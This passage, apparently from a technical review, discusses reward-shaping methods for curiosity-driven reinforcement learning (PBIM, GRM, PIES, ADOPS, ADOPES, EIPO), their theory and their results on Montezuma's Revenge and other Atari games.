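Neither experiment appears to have been independently replicated. Both papers include an agent trained without any bonus, which makes the change in the long cliff results much easier to notice.

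## Montezuma's Revenge and the methods proposed after PBIM failed there

Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test for PBIM than DoorKey or cliff walking, where episodes are short and a random agent can find the goal by luck. Its episodes can last thousands of steps, and agents usually need a novelty bonus to find any rewards. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues trained PPO agents with RND on this game. They used Burda and colleagues' settings for 32 parallel workers, with an intrinsic discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, but divided the game's rewards by 1,000 instead of clipping them. PBIM, GRM and an older method called PIES all failed to beat the plain RND bonus, so Forbes and colleagues proposed a replacement, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS).

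### PBIM freezes the agent

Neither version of PBIM scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. The policy almost immediately gave standing still a probability of nearly 1, so the agent never explored. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the correction PBIM applies at the end of an episode, which reached a magnitude of around 10¹⁹ with and without normalization. They conclude that PBIM should be limited to shorter episodes and discount factors closer to 1.

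An agent that never moves probably survives until the time limit, where the corrections are largest, so standing still looks like the result of a destructive update rather than a strategy for avoiding the correction. Forbes and colleagues trained only one agent with each version. That would be too few for a close comparison, but both agents failed completely and the rewards were the size the formula predicts.

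### Short delays still lose to the plain bonus

GRM with a short delay avoids the explosion. To choose the delay D, Forbes and colleagues ran normalized GRM once at each of a wide range of values. Shorter delays did better, and D = 1 did best. They then trained ten agents with normalization and ten without, all with D = 1. Both groups scored significantly lower than 20 agents with the plain RND bonus (p = 0.009 with normalization and 0.031 without).

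Results on the long cliff had already suggested that short delays might be better, since the agents with D = 1 reached the highest rewards during training, but in DoorKey D = 10 was the most consistent. Forbes and colleagues attribute the trend in Montezuma's Revenge to exploding corrections. Their explanation is convincing for very long delays, because a delay of 1,000 steps multiplies each bonus by about 23,000. But a delay of 10 steps multiplies it by only 1.11, and a delay of 100 by 2.7, so if D = 1 really is better than delays of that length, there must be another reason. With one run per delay, the difference could also be chance.

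Normalization seemed to hurt slightly, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.37). Forbes and colleagues suggest that a bias towards long episodes does little harm in this game, where rewards are never negative and a longer life gives more chances to score. The GRM formula supports this idea. Without normalization and with D = 1, an ordinary step in a region of constant novelty f gives a reward close to zero, but the step that ends the episode gives −f/γ. An agent that hasn't yet learned to account for rewards beyond this one will try to stay alive. Normalization removes most of that incentive.

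Forbes and colleagues argue that GRM with D = 1 did worse than the plain bonus because it removes too much useful information by forcing the total intrinsic return to be independent of the agent's actions. Another possible reason is that the critic learns the corrections too quickly, since with RND and D = 1 they depend almost entirely on the current observation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

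It also doesn't include an agent trained without a bonus, so it can't show whether GRM helped. Published scores from other setups don't settle this, because they vary too much: PPO without a bonus scored 2,497 in Burda and colleagues' experiments but 0.2 in a 2022 comparison.

### Fading the bonus out

Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) is a simpler method that removes the shaping reward before training ends. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. They wanted a method that accepts any reward as advice, leaves the optimal policies unchanged and speeds up learning when the advice is good. They first added the missing correction term to Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion. This preserved the optimal policies, but good advice no longer sped up learning.

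In PIES, the agent instead learns separate action-values for the task reward and the advice, and chooses its actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so after C episodes the agent acts on the task's values alone. Bad advice can still mislead the agent before then, so the guarantee applies only to the policy it can eventually learn.

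The designer has to choose C in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that with a fixed schedule, an agent can waste training on bad advice or stop using good advice too soon.

Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES to curiosity by applying the falling weight directly to the RND bonus. The weight fell by 1/15,000 per training iteration and reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero. The scores never recovered, even though the agents had the correct objective for the second half of training, when there was no bonus. They finished below plain RND, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

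Fading a bonus doesn't always cause such a collapse. In the 2022 comparison, RND agents with a fading bonus scored 2,217 in Montezuma's Revenge, not far below the 2,500 that otherwise identical agents scored with a constant bonus. The fading bonus's weight stopped falling at a preset minimum, which may not have been zero.

For the first half of training, PIES is RND with a gradually shrinking bonus, so its good early performance also suggests that the usual bonus weight of 1 was too high. Forbes and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

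### ADOPS: changing the bonus only when it changes the choice

PBIM and GRM cancel every bonus, whether or not it conflicts with the task. ADOPS changes a bonus only if it would make an action that is worse for the task look attractive or a good action look unattractive. It checks this using separate estimates of extrinsic and intrinsic returns, which RND agents with two critics already have in part.

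Let V_E and V_I be the expected extrinsic and intrinsic returns from the current state under the current policy. Let Q_E be the expected extrinsic return if the agent first takes the action in question. The action leads to state s' and has a bonus of F. Its total value is then Q_E + F + γV_I(s'), compared with V_E + V_I for the policy's usual behaviour. Call the difference Ω:

Ω = V_E + V_I − [Q_E + F + γV_I(s')]

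The adjustment F₂ depends on whether the action is worse for the task than the policy's average:

F₂ = min(0, Ω − ε), if Q_E < V_E

F₂ = max(0, Ω), if Q_E ≥ V_E

The agent receives F + F₂ as its intrinsic reward. Forbes and colleagues set ε, a very small positive constant, to 10⁻⁷. In the first case, the rule lowers the bonus until the action's total is just below V_E + V_I, unless the total is already lower. In the second case, the rule raises the bonus until the total is at least V_E + V_I.

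Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. Action A is worth 4 for the task and action B is worth 6, so V_E = 5. But A leads somewhere more novel:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Task value Q_E | 4 | 6 |
| Bonus F | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Later intrinsic return γV_I(s') | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total before the adjustment | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Adjustment F₂ | −0.5 − ε | +0.5 |
| Intrinsic reward paid | 1 − ε | 0.6 |
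| Total after the adjustment | 7 − ε | 7 |

The average intrinsic return V_I is 2, so V_E + V_I is 7. Before the adjustment, curiosity makes A look better than B. A is worse than average for the task, so the first case applies and its bonus falls. B is better than average, so the second case applies and its bonus rises. If the two bonuses were swapped, the totals would be 6.1 for A and 7.9 for B, and ADOPS would leave both unchanged because A would already be below average and B above it, as they are for the task.

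Because the rule compares values directly, it doesn't need the intrinsic rewards to cancel. It also doesn't require episodes to end or the bonus to be future-agnostic. It allows useful rewards that GRM must cancel, such as a bonus equal to the task reward.

Forbes and colleagues first describe an ideal version that uses the values of optimal policies. The agent doesn't know these values, so the practical version uses those of its current policy. Their extended abstract uses the next intrinsic action-value where the full paper uses V_I(s'). The two terms are equal on average over the policy's next action, but not for each action.

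### Stable policies and a very small margin

The rule ensures that an action is at least as good as the policy's average with the bonus if and only if it is without the bonus. This doesn't by itself guarantee that the best action stays best. Suppose that, in some state, action a has a task value of 7 and no intrinsic return, while action b has a task value of 6 and an intrinsic return of 3.

If the agent always chooses b, then V_E + V_I = 9. ADOPS raises the total for a from 7 to 9, which only matches b, so the agent gains nothing by switching. If the agent always chooses a, then V_E + V_I = 7, and ADOPS lowers the total for b from 9 to 7 − ε, which makes b strictly worse.

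Forbes and colleagues describe the policy of always choosing b as unstable. More generally, a policy is unstable if changing its action in one state gives a new policy that looks at least as good when judged from the old policy and strictly better when judged from the new one. Their theorem assumes that training converges only to stable policies. They consider this reasonable because an agent that sometimes tries action a should discover that a is better.

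But the advantage the agent has to discover can be extremely small. Suppose the agent mixes the two actions and the critics' combined estimate V_E + V_I lies between 7 and 9. ADOPS then raises the total for a to that estimate and lowers the total for b to ε below it, so the advantage of a is only 10⁻⁷, although a is better by 1 for the task. Potential-based shaping would keep the difference of 1. In the earlier table, ADOPS likewise reduces B's advantage from 2 to 10⁻⁷.

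Such a small margin may be lost to rounding. Neural networks often use 32-bit numbers, which are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart near 7, so subtracting 10⁻⁷ from 7 leaves it unchanged. A larger ε would give the agent a clearer signal. The rule lowers a bonus only when it is large enough to change the agent's choice, so the rule also becomes less strict as bonuses fade. Until then, an agent with perfect critics may be nearly indifferent between a good action and a novel one. This could help it explore, but gives it almost no reason to settle on the better action.

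### Learned critics can choose the wrong case

The main proof uses exact values. To extend it to learned critics, Forbes and colleagues assume that the value estimates converge with a bounded error. They then argue in one paragraph that ADOPS converges at least as reliably, in the worst case, as the same algorithm without ADOPS.

A bounded error is not enough, because the rule depends on the sign of Q_E − V_E. Suppose an action is worse than average for the task by 0.01, but the critics overestimate Q_E − V_E by 0.02. ADOPS then treats the action as better than average and, if its total is low, raises its bonus when it should leave the action alone or penalize it. To guarantee the correct sign, the errors must be smaller than the difference between each action's task value and the policy's average.

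Ties are even harder to handle, because a tiny error can put one of two actions that are equally good for the task in the first case, where its bonus can fall but not rise. The agent may still learn an optimal policy, but the theorem's claim that the rule preserves all optimal policies no longer holds.

PPO adds another source of error because its critics estimate V but not Q. One common substitute for Q_E is R + γV_E(s'), the reward the agent just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. When the outcome of an action is partly random, this substitute reflects luck as well as the quality of the action, so a good action with an unlucky outcome would look worse than average.

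The critics' estimates can also reinforce themselves. The proof treats V_I as the value of the adjusted bonuses, but the adjustment itself depends on V_I. Suppose the agent has not yet found any task reward, so that Q_E and V_E are both zero everywhere. Every action then falls into the second case, and the adjusted bonus is

F + F₂ = max(F, V_I − γV_I(s'))

Suppose the intrinsic critic estimates V_I = 2 and γV_I(s') = 1.5, but the room has become familiar and the bonus has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. ADOPS adds 0.4, so the agent still receives 0.5. If the critic learns from this adjusted bonus, its target is again 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so its estimate stays the same even though the novelty is nearly gone.

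In practice, estimates of zero are rarely exact, so small errors would put some actions in the first case and others in the second. That would avoid a permanent bonus, but the choice between the two cases would be partly arbitrary. Such arbitrary choices are most likely early in training, before the agent has seen enough rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. Bahrpeyma's survey notes that the guarantee depends on the stable-policy condition, which is an assumption about the learning process.

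### ADOPES phases the adjustment in

Forbes and colleagues also recognized that the critics are less reliable early in training. They combined ADOPS with the schedule from PIES and called the result action-dependent optimality-preserving explicit shaping (ADOPES). It multiplies the adjustment F₂ by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training:

F'(t) = F(t) + ζF₂(t)

The agent receives the plain RND bonus when ζ = 0 and the full ADOPS reward when ζ = 1. PIES removes the bonus as training continues, while ADOPES keeps it and gradually adjusts it so that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The theorem applies only once ζ reaches 1.

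A third version starts with half the usual RND bonus, to test whether the default weight was too high. It learned faster than the other agents, which supports Forbes and colleagues' explanation for why PIES started well. But the paper does not include plain RND agents with half the bonus, so some of the faster learning may not be due to ADOPES.

| Method | Runs | Result compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
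| PBIM, normalized and unnormalized | 1 each | Never scored |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 10 | Lower, p = 0.009 |
| GRM, D = 1, unnormalized | 10 | Lower, p = 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | Lower, p = 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, no p-value reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher, p = 0.038 |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher, no p-value reported |

All three ADOPS versions beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001, and they also beat PBIM and GRM. Their advantage over plain RND is much less certain. Only ADOPES had a reported significant improvement over RND, and its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a simple correction for testing three versions, which requires a value below about 0.017. After the same kind of correction for the two GRM variants, only the normalized one is significantly worse than RND.

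The results therefore show that ADOPS hurt performance much less than the earlier methods in this game, but they are weaker evidence that it improves on the bonus it starts from. Forbes and colleagues argue that ADOPS succeeds because it lets intrinsic returns depend on the agent's actions, but they don't report how often the adjustment changed a bonus or by how much. If the adjustment rarely made a difference, ADOPS would behave much like plain RND and would still beat PBIM, GRM and PIES.

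A higher score also doesn't confirm that the optimal policies are unchanged. No evidence was reported that any of the agents had reached an optimal policy, and one would be hard to compute for the whole game. The experiment tests how well agents learn with the adjusted reward, while the theorem concerns the policy a sufficiently capable learner would eventually reach.

### EIPO tunes the weight of curiosity

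Another method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), leaves the bonus unchanged and continually adjusts the weight of the task reward relative to it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. EIPO starts by allowing the agent to maximize the sum of task reward and bonus only with policies that earn the maximum possible task return.

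An exact solution to this problem would be optimal for the task. However, among policies with the same task return, the one with the most intrinsic reward ranks highest, so optimal policies are not all equally attractive. This is harmless if the designer needs only one good policy, but the guarantee differs from PBIM's.

The maximum task return is unknown, so EIPO trains two policies. The mixed policy learns from task rewards and bonuses, while the extrinsic policy learns to maximize the task reward alone. The extrinsic policy's current return stands in for the unknown maximum. EIPO gives the mixed policy the reward

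(1 + α)R + F

and updates the weight α by

α ← α − β(J_E(mixed) − J_E(extrinsic))

where J_E is a policy's expected task return and β is a step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the extrinsic policy, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls and curiosity counts for more. To avoid collecting separate data for each policy at every update, the program alternates between them and uses data from one to estimate how the other would do.

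Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. A goal at the top gives a task reward, while objects in the bottom corridor move to new random positions in each episode and so keep attracting an RND agent. Under EIPO, α fell during roughly the first 500,000 steps, stabilized as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps. The moving objects distracted the RND agents, which earned less than the EIPO agents. The EIPO agents also earned slightly more than agents without a bonus.

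The practical constraint is much weaker than the original one. Two policies that both score zero satisfy it, even if a much better policy exists. The method also assumes the two policies are similar, because otherwise data from one is of little use for evaluating the other. Chen and colleagues replace one of the value functions in their derivation with a simpler one, because the original was hard to learn while α kept changing.

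Even with accurate estimates, α can change too slowly to remove a small distraction. Suppose a detour adds 1 to the intrinsic return but reduces task return by 0.01. The mixed policy avoids it only if (1 + α) × 0.01 is greater than 1, so α must exceed 99. Chen and colleagues started α at 0.5 and used β = 0.005. At that rate, a loss of 0.01 raises α by 0.00005 per update, and α would take nearly two million updates to reach 99. Most of their training runs had 3,000 iterations. In that time, the policy would stop taking the detour only if the bonus itself shrank.

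### Results across Atari games

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. Across games, a randomly chosen RND run beat a run without a bonus 49% of the time, while an EIPO run did so 65% of the time (95% confidence interval: 62% to 67%). EIPO also beat a fading RND bonus 59% of the time.

The mean scores in four games show where the differences arose. Except for the plain RND column, all the bonus methods in the table also rescale the game's rewards as training proceeds:

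| Game | No bonus | Plain RND | RND, rescaled rewards | Fading RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, EIPO kept the benefit of RND but did not improve on RND with rescaled rewards. Its larger gains came in games where curiosity distracts the agent, such as Star Gunner. In James Bond, rescaling the rewards alone produced most of the improvement over plain RND's low score.

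Chen and colleagues also tried several fixed bonus weights in six games. No single weight was best in all six, and the best weight for each game was hard to predict. James Bond, usually considered easy to explore, did better with a large bonus than with a very small one. This makes it less surprising that the default weight was a poor choice in the PIES experiment.

EIPO's gains were less consistent with the ICM bonus than with RND. In the racing game Enduro, EIPO could not fully suppress the bonus and performed poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the best initial α and step size may depend on the type of bonus. If so, EIPO replaces one setting that needs tuning with others.

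Forbes and colleagues criticize EIPO for needing extra network components and for lacking a proof that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but they did not include it in their Montezuma experiment. Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable because the experiments used different networks, reward scaling and intrinsic discounting setups. It is therefore unclear whether ADOPS or EIPO is better on the same task.

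### Later assessments

Bahrpeyma credits ADOPS with keeping the benefit of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge, and writes that the earlier corrections failed to outperform "unshaped exploration". This wording makes GRM's result look worse than it was. The comparison agents received the ordinary RND bonus, so GRM lost to a strong exploration method and might still have beaten an agent without a bonus.

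The survey also notes that most theoretical work has focused on when shaping is safe, and much less on when it speeds up learning. This gap matters especially here because PBIM and GRM were safe in theory but made exploration worse in practice.

*Reward-Zero* (2026), which derives rewards from language descriptions, similarly notes that methods that convert learned bonuses into potential differences still face trade-offs between theoretical guarantees and performance. This is a general remark, not a test result for PBIM, GRM or ADOPS.

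Forbes and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance for ADOPS only among methods that use intrinsic rewards and preserve the optimal policies. This is a narrower claim than a record for Montezuma's Revenge. A fair comparison with other exploration methods would have to give each method the same amount of training and the same access to the game.
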